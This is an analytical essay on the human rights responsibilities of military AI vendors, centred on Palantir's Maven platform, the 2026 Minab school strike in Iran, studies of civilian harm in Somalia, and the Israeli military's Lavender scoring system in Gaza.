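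The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Human Rights Risks Briefing* (2019) on Palantir explains that governments have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them, which they meet through due diligence. In a letter to Palantir, Amnesty International (2025) emphasised that the corporate responsibility is independent of the state's and goes beyond obeying national law. A failure by either the government or its supplier therefore doesn't excuse the other.

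In wartime, companies should also respect the law of war. The principles do not normally address harm from a lawful strike on a rocket launcher, but they would address the strike on the truck full of drainpipes if the staff skipped a check that the law required.

The principles describe three ways a company can be connected to a harm, and each calls for a different response. The examples in the table are variations on the truck case.

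| Relation to the harm | What the company should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it through its own conduct | Stop, prevent a repetition and provide a remedy | The vendor itself publishes the driver's private messages |
| Contributing to it alongside others | Stop its own part, press the others to stop and share in the remedy | The vendor shows a doubtful match as a firm line, and the staff rely on it |
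| Being directly linked to it through a customer | Press the customer to change and consider ending the relationship | The vendor shows the doubt clearly, but the staff switch off the warning and strike |

A company that is only linked to a harm may choose to provide a remedy but does not have to. It must, however, use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the customer does. Leverage can come from contract terms, training and support, or being hard to replace. Palantir has more leverage with the Pentagon than a paper maker would, and will have still more if Maven becomes the main platform for command.

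John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drew up the principles, argued in 2017 that whether a company contributed to a harm or was only linked to it depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and what it did to prevent it. A vendor that learns of repeated unlawful strikes and keeps supplying its software without objecting could move from being linked to the harm to contributing to it, even if the software never changes.

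The processor defence does little for Palantir under this scheme. At best it helps to show that the customer caused the harm. Palantir may still have contributed, since a processor can design a misleading screen, and a vendor can be linked to harm without making any decision. NYU Stern concludes that the 2020 post is in "direct contradiction" to Palantir's human rights policy. That is too strong if the company was only describing its role in data law. But the post does contradict the policy if Palantir uses it to disclaim responsibility for downstream use, as NYU Stern says it has.

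### Palantir's human rights policy and its critics

In the April 2025 letter, Bowman listed four ways Palantir reduces human rights risks: it builds privacy protections into its products, assesses customers before work begins, reviews new uses of the products, and responds to concerns about how third parties use them. The first two happen before the customer starts using the products. NYU Stern quotes a sentence from the policy with the same emphasis, in which Palantir says its best defences are product design and checking for risk before an engagement.

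Early checks are valuable because refusing a contract is easier than leaving one. But both the customer and the war can change after the contract is signed. A vendor could assess an army in peacetime, find well-trained lawyers and long reviews, and three years later be supplying the same army as it tries to strike a thousand targets in a day. The fourth measure would have to deal with this, and it is the one Palantir describes as reactive.

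NYU Stern asks Palantir to do more at this stage by assessing human rights impacts during a contract as well as before it, writing permitted and forbidden uses into contracts along with a right to terminate, monitoring how customers use its tools, and publishing what it can about high-risk work. It also suggests building limits into the software that block or flag forbidden uses. A targeting platform could, for example, hold any order to strike a target on the no-strike list until a senior officer gives a reason.

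Monitoring is the hardest of these for a military supplier, because the records of a strike are usually secret and an army at war won't give them to a company's ethics staff. Palantir could still ask for some of the information it needs. Some of its employees already hold security clearances and work with military users, and a contract could require the customer to report how often staff override warnings, without naming targets. A customer's refusal to provide even that would be relevant to whether Palantir should continue supplying it.

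The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, tested the policy in 2026 by asking Palantir how it applied to the company's work for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Bowman answered on 6 March, and much of the answer concerns responsibility in general. Palantir (2026) wrote that legal duties are only "the floor" for its assessments of risk, and that it regularly turns down work that does not fit its values. It also said it had begun building principles from the law of war into its defence platform years earlier, although no government customer had required it. It said confidentiality prevented it from being more specific.

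Bowman also quoted Palantir's code of conduct, under which technology "is not ethically neutral, and can be used for good or harm". Palantir says that because its tools matter so much, it should work with institutions whose tasks are in tension with human rights, so that they have well-designed software. It doesn't rely on Joseph Pitt's argument that tools are neutral, and anyone who defends the company with that argument contradicts its code.

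This argument has some merit. If every scrupulous company refused to build targeting software, armies would buy it from companies that cared less, and the no-strike list might be harder to find on the screen. But the argument needs evidence that Palantir's presence makes a difference. It is also dangerous, because Palantir could cite any abuse by a customer as another reason to stay and help.

EFF accepted Palantir's correction that the company had no contract with the border agency CBP, and recognised that secrecy can limit what a company may disclose. But it objected that Palantir had given "a legal answer to a human rights question" by citing privacy law and data-sharing agreements. EFF had asked what reports of misuse Palantir had received, what it had changed as a result and how quickly, and it says the company cited its internal framework instead. Under the UN principles due diligence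 is continuous, so complaints, leaks, court testimony and press reports should each lead to a new review. For targeting software, a strike that killed civilians, such as the one on the school in Minab, would be an obvious reason for one.

Bowman's letter also relies on audit logs, which record everything users do on the platform. EFF replies that repressive governments have often kept excellent records of their own abuses. A log helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Prospect retells a story from *The Contrarian*, Max Chafkin's biography of Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel, in which a former engineer recalled government clients who suggested looking up ex-girlfriends. Palantir's staff reminded them that the system logged every search, then let them search for whomever they liked. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how misuse can be recorded without being prevented.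 An army might likewise keep a complete log of who approved a bad target without anyone having questioned it.

EFF's other main objection is that human rights are "an outcome, not just a process". If this means that any bad outcome proves a vendor failed, it asks too much. Careful companies will sometimes have customers who do terrible things, and under the UN principles a linked company's responsibility depends largely on how it tried to prevent them. EFF's stronger point is that a process has to be capable of changing the outcome. If Palantir can't name a case in which its review led it to alter, restrict or end a defence contract, outsiders can't tell whether the review is more than a formality. The letter says that such refusals happen regularly but gives no examples.

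### Deference to elected governments

Palantir has a more principled reason for leaving decisions to its customers. In a *Washington Post* article in 2019, Karp argued that public policy belongs to "elected representatives and judges", not to "unelected engineers running global businesses". Mosley told British MPs in July 2025 that Palantir, unlike some technology companies, does not "pick and choose" which government policies to support.

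Many people who dislike Palantir should find this appealing in other cases. Few would want the head of a software company to decide whether their country may defend itself, or to veto a strike because he disagreed with the war. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and the government also knows more about the enemy and has lawyers and courts to check its decisions.

Michael Posner, who directs the Center for Business and Human Rights at NYU Stern, replied in *How Palantir Falls Short of Responsible Corporate Conduct* (2019) that companies like Palantir choose whom they do business with. He argues that this choice obliges them to deal with the harmful consequences of the relationship, and that Karp sets the standard too low when he says no leader should knowingly allow illegal use of a product. An elected government's right to choose its policy doesn't entitle it to every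 company's help in carrying it out.

Palantir's conduct supports Posner. Less than three months after telling MPs that Palantir didn't pick and choose, Mosley said the company would not bid for work on the British government's digital identity scheme. "It wasn't in the manifesto," he told Times Radio, adding that voters should decide on it first. In the letter to EFF, Palantir says that it turns down work and would never build a master list for watching citizens, because that would conflict with its values. These decisions may be admirable, but in making them Palantir is exercising the judgement that Karp wanted to leave to elected officials.

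Mosley insisted he was being consistent, because he deferred to the voters and they had not been asked. This version of the argument would exclude much military work, since governments seldom put wars in their manifestos. In June 2026, a CNBC interviewer suggested to Karp that the Iran war was unpopular and that the Democrats had been opposing it. He answered that people shouldn't discuss AI in party terms. If the lack of a mandate was a good reason to stay out of digital identity, it is at least a reason to ask questions about targeting in an unpopular war.

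Deference is also easier to justify to a country's own citizens than to people abroad. An American who objects to how the Pentagon uses Maven can vote against the government, but the driver of the truck and the people who live beside the road can't. They depend on the law of war and on the care of everyone involved in the strike, which is why a company's responsibility remains separate from the state's under the UN principles.

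The argument does succeed against the demand that a vendor control individual strikes from its head office. A vendor should not normally have that control, and customers have good reason to prevent it. In October 2026, after disruptions to the Starlink satellite service in Ukraine, Mosley told Reuters that neither Palantir nor the American government could switch off NATO's version of Maven, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026). His statement was meant to reassure allies who worried about depending on an American company.

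If Palantir really can't stop NATO from using Maven, it is less responsible for what happens after delivery than a company that could turn the system off. But it knew this when it made the sale. A vendor that will have less control later should take more care beforehand in choosing the customer, designing the approval steps and writing the contract. Mosley was also speaking only of switching the system off, and a company that provides updates and engineers can influence a customer in other ways.

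### Investors and the civilian-protection pitch

In October 2024 Reuters reported that Storebrand Asset Management, a large Norwegian investor, had sold its shares in Palantir because of the company's sales to Israel for use in the occupied Palestinian territories. Storebrand feared that keeping the shares might put it in breach of international humanitarian law and human rights standards. Its reasons included predictive policing, the use of data to forecast who will commit an offence.

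Palantir wrote to Albanese seven months later that it had never supported predictive policing in Israel "or indeed, anywhere else". This is hard to reconcile with Prospect's account of a secret six-year programme in New Orleans, in which the company combined police data, public records and social media to predict who would commit crimes. Palantir may define predictive policing more narrowly than its critics do, but investors still have some reason to want evidence beyond the company's own statement.

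Storebrand's sale of its shares did not noticeably hurt Palantir, whose market value rose from $50 billion to nearly $300 billion in the year to May 2025, according to MPR News. Such exclusions are mostly about the investor's own part in a harm. Under the UN principles, a supplier should consider whether it is linked to abuses through a business relationship and has any leverage to stop them. Storebrand was considering the same questions about itself.

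Other shareholders have kept their shares and tried to use them to influence Palantir. A proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in Seattle, calls on the company to publish the results of a human rights impact assessment. It points out that Palantir claims to follow the UN principles but does not disclose whether it carries out such assessments. *Customer Use of Products Contributing to Human Rights Harms at Palantir Technologies*, on the website of PRI, a UN-supported investor network, presents a proposal about conflict zones. Its sponsors cite a 40 percent rise in civilian deaths in conflict and treat these areas as a financial risk as well as a moral one. Both proposals ask Palantir for evidence that its policy operates as described, and neither asks it to leave defence work.

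By November 2026 Palantir was emphasising the protection of civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this focus with the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. The timing gives some grounds for suspicion, but the theme isn't new. Bowman had written in both letters about building the law of war into the software, and Karp's March definition of a successful operation included few innocent deaths. Features such as a link to the no-strike list could well save lives.

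Palantir's pitch that its software can prevent civilian deaths makes it harder to maintain that responsibility lies only with the customer. If the company takes credit for design choices that prevent deaths, it must also accept some responsibility for worse choices that fail to prevent them. Someone could also test the claim by comparing strikes planned with and without the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published the same day as TIME's report, found no evidence that early military AI had reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia.

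## The Minab school strike and the record on civilian harm

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, while children were there. American forces used the Maven Smart System that day to help strike more than 1,000 targets, and their records still listed the school building as military. The case is a good test of the comparison with spreadsheets because an out-of-date entry seems to have been a main cause of the strike, and a spreadsheet can hold one as easily as Maven can.

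### Two missiles and an old entry

Much of what the public knows about the strike comes from the UN's three-member fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its report in September. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), an article from the activist outlet YAC News, quotes the report at length. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighboring Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Weapons specialists identified the munition as an American Tomahawk cruise missile. One missile hit the school's lower floor. Many of the children who had gone upstairs died when a second missile hit the floor above.

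The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", so the missile did not hit the school by missing the base. But people can aim at a building without knowing what it is, as the B-2 crew did in Belgrade.

Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. The UN mission reports at least 156. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the same total and says 120 were children. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 in March. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) attributes a figure of 168 to Iranian state media, and The New York Times (2026) attributes one of at least 175 to Iranian officials.

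The school building had once been part of the base. According to Torpey, satellite images suggest that builders had finished separating the two with walls and new entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A text reposted by the Dutch group Palestina Komitee, citing CNN, dates the separation to 2016 at the latest. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's database still classed it as a military site. That entry had been wrong for about nine years.

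At least one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who prepared the strike never saw the notes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, lists the missed notes and the unconnected systems as the investigators' two central findings.

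### The inquiries by December 2026

By 11 March, according to the New York Times, a preliminary American inquiry had reached the view that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the data. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, also stated that the building was on an American target list and that staff may have mistaken it for a military site. The military then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who launched the missiles.

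The Pentagon has not published the result. Members of Congress called for its release in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a related review of the intelligence. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds, citing Bloomberg, that the report had been nearly finished for months. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor found on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released the report.

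The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. In March President Trump said he thought Iran had carried it out, and he later said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Torpey's article, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

The UN mission went further than the preliminary American findings and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes on the school and on a sports facility were war crimes (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). It said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, that this "went beyond mere negligence", and that those responsible had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds to believe"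 is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity (Global Issues, 2026, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*), so it is hard to dismiss the mission as friendly to Tehran.

The finding on verification is convincing, since anyone with a search engine could have found the school. Recklessness is harder to judge from outside because it depends on what particular people knew about the risk. The best evidence on that is probably in the unpublished report.

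### What is known about Maven's part

American forces used Maven on a large scale in this war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon described its use there to Palantir's customers in March. Brian Hudson, in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Even if that is right, it doesn't show what the software did with the Minab school as a target.

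Our account of Maven's role depends on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's review and spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed by Torpey. Staff put the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this.

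This is the most specific evidence about Maven's role, but it is second-hand, and officials whose colleagues made the mistake might prefer to share the blame with a contractor. Earlier leaks had a different emphasis. In March officials considered AI an unlikely cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The accounts are compatible, because some people may have trusted the software to flag an entry that others had left uncorrected.

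Several popular claims go beyond the evidence. Nobody has shown that the staff would have dropped the target if Maven had ranked it lower, or that they would have checked a map if they had had more time. There is also no public evidence that a language model chose the school. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that the company's model, Claude, was widely used in the war but did not draw up target lists. The source had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the fact that the building was in a database long before Claude existed.

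### Baker's argument about lost judgement

Kevin Baker wrote *Kill Chain* in March, when members of Congress and journalists were asking whether Claude had selected the school. He thinks this was the wrong question. He borrows Morgan Ames's idea that "charismatic" technologies draw attention away from everything around them, and argues that chatbots distracted critics of AI as much as its promoters. In his view, people discussed hallucination and alignment when they should have discussed a database and the process that turned its entries into strikes. He writes that calling the result an "AI problem" gives "a place to hide" to the people who chose to go to war, chose to shorten the kill chain, and decided that deliberation was a delay.

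Baker explains the error itself in terms of judgement, arguing that an organisation that runs on written procedure still needs people who notice when a case doesn't fit the categories. It cannot easily admit this, because its authority rests on seeming to follow rules. People therefore notice such cases informally, in meetings, in arguments and during the tedious work of moving a target from one system to another. A reformer who looks only at the official steps sees these activities as wasted time and removes them. Baker's example is Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, who admires how bees share their scouts' findings without weekly reports or presentations. Baker replies that nobody can question a signal that passes without mediation.

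He supports this with two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders, recommended fifty strikes in the fastest targeting cycle the United States had run until then. The bombs were accurate, but none killed its intended target. John Fyfe, an American officer who studied the air operations centre, found that British officers there reconsidered risks more methodically than their American colleagues. The shifts the British led had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage.

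The British officers' slower pace may explain their result, but so may their stricter rules of engagement. Garlasco's strikes failed because the intelligence was poor, so another hour on each would have helped only if someone had used it to test that intelligence. Both cases predate Palantir's work for the Pentagon. This supports Baker's point that the problem is older than the software, but it also makes it harder to hold Maven responsible for the problem.

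A stronger objection comes from Baker's own essay, which quotes a former senior defence official asking how the mistake could have gone unnoticed when the building had been on a target list for years. Even if the staff who prepared the opening strikes had only minutes to check it, the military as a whole had had most of a decade. The CIA had weeks to check its one target in Belgrade and still bombed an embassy. Having time to check a target is evidently not enough unless someone is responsible for questioning its entry on the list.

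Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, made much the same point to O'Connor. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies the existing process can make the same errors faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

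Baker is right about the chatbot, but he wrote before the leaks about over-reliance, which complicate his argument in one respect. If the officials are correct, the AI in Maven did contribute, because people believed it was checking their work. Even when a review step remains in place, people can stop raising doubts there if they all assume the software has already checked the work.

### Time for verification

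Elke Schwarz warned that putting speed first leaves very little time to verify targets, and Louis Mosley of Palantir replied that faster decisions were a consequence of efficiency. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

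Mosley's reply would be a good one if the time saved had gone into checking. At Minab the opposite seems to have happened. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation. Efficiency gave commanders and politicians a choice about how to use the time saved, and they chose to use it for more strikes.

### The same entry in a spreadsheet

The same outdated record could have led to the same strike if the staff had kept it in Excel. A planner would have copied the site's name, category and coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's database into a row. The site would have been listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, with no record of a playground, and the real base next door would have made the listing plausible. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that such an error can pass through several reviews without any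 targeting platform.

Maven may still have made a difference in three ways. First, its users may have expected it to make checks that they would not expect of a spreadsheet. An officer using Excel knows that someone still has to check whether a building has become a school. Palantir, by contrast, advertised automatic warnings about out-of-date intelligence in its 2023 brochure for Target Workbench. The brochure doesn't mention Maven, and there is no evidence that anyone at Central Command had read it, but it shows that expecting such warnings from a Palantir product would not have been strange.

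Maven also removes the step of copying coordinates between programs, when someone might have looked at the satellite image and noticed a football pitch. That step is a weak safeguard, since most people who copy coordinates all day would not notice the pitch.

The effect of volume is probably the most important. Suppose one in every 200 entries on an old-fashioned target list is really a school, a clinic or a home, and the staff can strike 100 targets on the first day. They would make an average of 0.5 such mistakes that day. If software let them strike 1,000 targets and caught four-fifths of the bad entries, one in every 1,000 would still be wrong, and they would make an average of one mistake that day. Each strike would be five times safer, but the number of mistakes would double. Semafor raises this possibility, noting that automation might be safer in the aggregate but could still, in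 the grimmest case, make deadly errors at scale.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on whether the extra strikes were necessary. If the strikes destroyed launchers that would have killed people elsewhere, or ended the war sooner, they might have saved more civilians than they killed. So far, there is little evidence of this in the Iran war. By July the head of Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

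It is also uncertain whether a slower force would have spared this school. Planners limited to 100 strikes would have had to leave most candidate targets for later. But the school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base near the Strait of Hormuz, and such a base would rank high on any target list.

### Who could have prevented the strike

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which kept the database, had the longest opportunity to correct the entry but left it unchanged for years after the walls went up. An agency with many thousands of sites can't inspect each one every month, so somebody has to decide which entries to renew first. A defensible rule would be to recheck any entry, whatever its age, before it goes on a list for attack. The agency's responsibility is greater because an analyst had already done the work. The information existed, but poor management left the analyst's system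 unconnected to the main database.

The targeting staff at Central Command turned the entry into coordinates. Under the law of war, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check the target, and they can't hand this duty to a database or a program. The staff have some excuse if their superiors gave them a thousand targets and a deadline, but looking up a building on a public map takes about a minute. Their belief that Maven would flag bad records is a poor excuse unless somebody told them it would.

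The public doesn't know who approved this target or what that person saw. If the file contained only a military label and a set of coordinates, the commander could not have recognised the school from it. But a commander who approves targets in bulk can ask how old the entries are and postpone any fixed target that nobody has looked at recently, because a building will still be there tomorrow. This makes Minab a worse failure than a mistake about a moving truck, where waiting might mean losing the chance to strike.

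The people who set the pace of the attack also bear responsibility. According to Torpey, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. It had also inherited an office, created at the wish of Congress, to prevent such mistakes. Michigan Public reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut that office back dramatically. Across the Defense Department, the teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. One person could not have checked 1,000 targets in any case, so whoever made the cuts while planning for speed took a foreseeable risk.

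In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) groups the Minab strike with two earlier ones. In 2015 American forces hit a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 they killed ten civilians in Kabul. The government called the first a tragic incident and the second a tragic mistake. Together, the three strikes suggest that the causes lie mainly in how the Pentagon works and would remain if it adopted a new program.

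Palantir's defence in this case is more specific than usual. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Palantir is not responsible for the data in the system or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. According to two people who know the contracts, the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This is a good answer to the charge that Palantir should have known about the school, because a company cannot be expected to inspect every building in a customer's files and may have no right to.

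It answers the charge about over-reliance less completely. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. A later improvement doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective, and we would not want companies to avoid safety improvements for fear of what they imply. But the new functions do show that Palantir was able to build such a check into its product. The disclaimer about "identifying intelligence deficiencies" is therefore more accurate about the contract than about what the software can do.

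The most important open question about Palantir's part is what it knew beforehand. If its staff had seen that officers trusted Maven to catch stale records, the company should have corrected them or built the check sooner. It was in a position to find out, because several former senior officers work for Palantir and some hold high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, but nobody has shown that they knew of the misunderstanding. It would also help to know whether the screen displayed the date of the last review, and what the training courses told users about old data. Palantir bears little responsibility if the date was in plain view, and somewhat more if the platform put a nine-year-old label beside fresh intelligence in the same typeface. Even then, it would bear much less than the people who kept the label, used it and left themselves no time to question it.

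### Barisha and Somalia

At Minab a spreadsheet might have led to the same result, but in an earlier case Maven detected something that people had missed. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Three farm workers were driving home from an olive press about 300 metres away. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, writes that Maven's image recognition detected their vehicle after the military's observers had overlooked it. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm.

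The military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian casualty, and it never released the results of a second review that it opened after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR. If his account is true, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion from the detection. A system that finds more vehicles gives a nervous commander more possible targets, and it protects civilians only if the commander also learns more about who is inside them.

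In November 2026, Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published Shabibi's study of whether such effects appear across a whole campaign. The study covers Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab for over a decade. According to Manson, Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, and engineers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Shabibi found that the introduction of AI was associated with increased civilian harm, and found no evidence that it reduced harm.

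This is useful evidence against the confident claim that such software makes war safer for civilians, because a sizeable improvement should have shown up in the record. It does not prove that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes made with and without the software in the same month. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. If commanders then ordered more strikes, or accepted more risk in each, civilian deaths could have risen even without Maven. Better reporting by journalists and villagers could also have raised the recorded number.

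The American military did not publicly connect Maven's algorithms with particular strikes until February 2024, after strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. Iraq's government said that the targets had included civilian sites.

### The case that better data saves civilians

People made targeting mistakes long before AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Minab itself gives supporters of data integration a strong argument. The correct information was already in an American computer in 2019, but it didn't reach the planners because two systems weren't connected. Platforms like Maven are meant to connect such systems. If someone had linked the analyst's notes to the target's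 record, an officer who clicked on the site might have read that it had changed.

Supporters make a similar claim about the Kabul strike of August 2021, which American forces carried out without Maven. That strike is no better evidence for the software than the Minab strike is against it. Drone crews had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he loaded into it for explosives. The strike killed ten people, seven of them children. A platform that linked the car to the man's employer might have saved them. But an Air Force review partly blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, and people who are sure that a container holds a bomb may interpret an aid group's address as a cover.

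The argument also requires the software to be accurate, and the published accuracy figures are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Image recognition has probably improved considerably since then. But even perfect object recognition would not have prevented the strike on the school, because the mistake was about what the building was used for.

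Lewis thinks that software could reduce civilian harm, but that armies rarely ask for features that would do it, and so they don't get them. This puts most of the responsibility on the customer, but vendors share some of it. Palantir has said that it built principles from the law of war into its platform before any government customer required it, so it could also add a warning about old records without being asked.

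The military could settle much of this dispute with records it already has or could easily keep. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether staff used Maven and for which steps, how old the record of the target was, how long people spent reviewing it, and whether they overrode a warning. They would also need a count of civilian casualties that did not depend only on the military's assessment, since the military rejected Barakat's claim. They could then compare similar strikes, such as attacks on fixed buildings under the same rules of engagement, and look at total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

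Even this might not be enough, because gross errors are fairly rare. If one strike in 1,000 hits a civilian building by mistake and the software halves that rate, researchers would need roughly 47,000 strikes with the software and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. There had been about 13,000 strikes in the Iran war after its first month or so.

An exercise would be quicker and would endanger nobody. The Army has already used its Scarlet Dragon exercises to measure how fast a small team can work with Maven. It could add 100 schools and clinics with outdated military labels to the target lists of two similar teams, one with the platform and one without, and count how many each team catches. If one team caught 50 and the other 70, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Repeating the test with ten minutes per target, and then with 72 seconds,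 would separate the effect of the software from the effect of the pace.

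## The Israeli military's Lavender database and Microsoft's cloud

The wrong label on the Minab school was an ordinary database entry, and the Israeli military has defended Lavender, a program its intelligence officers used in the Gaza war, as "simply a database". If that description is complete, Lavender does little that a spreadsheet can't. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, is also ordinary software, and shops and banks rent the same storage. But in 2025 Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli intelligence unit's access to Azure because of what the unit stored there.

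### How Lavender scored people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used this kind of targeting software. They said that Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known members, and it looked for other people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gives examples of what might raise a score in such a system, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

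At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said this number kept changing because it depended on the score the army required. When targets ran short, the army accepted lower scores, which at times added police officers and civil defence workers to the list.

According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had marked 90 percent of them correctly. The army then told officers to treat Lavender's results much like an order. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to hear whether the voice was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch a man who had been marked by mistake. B. said that many of the mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother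 or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. Two officers added that the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

B. also defended the system. He and everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point about grief is fair, but it supports using the score and the soldier's judgement to check each other, and an officer who listens only for a man's voice exercises little judgement.

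The officers are anonymous, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify such claims without access to the military's systems. The officers' accounts agree on the main points but not on every detail. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks in.

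### The military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian, which had also seen the officers' accounts, that Lavender's purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources and produce up-to-date "layers of information" on militants. It said that Lavender is not a list of people confirmed as targets, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or to try to predict whether someone is one. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) describes its tools as big data processing, which it says other armies also use.

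The military's and the officers' accounts of Lavender may be closer than they look. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, compares a layer to the coffee button in a map application, which shows cafés that meet a description. Lavender would do the same with people who meet somebody's description of a Hamas member. Elliott concludes that the military describes what the tool was for, while the officers describe how colleagues used it in the first weeks of the war. This is plausible, because an officer with only 20 seconds could use the program as a list of targets even if an analyst with an afternoon would use it as a research aid.

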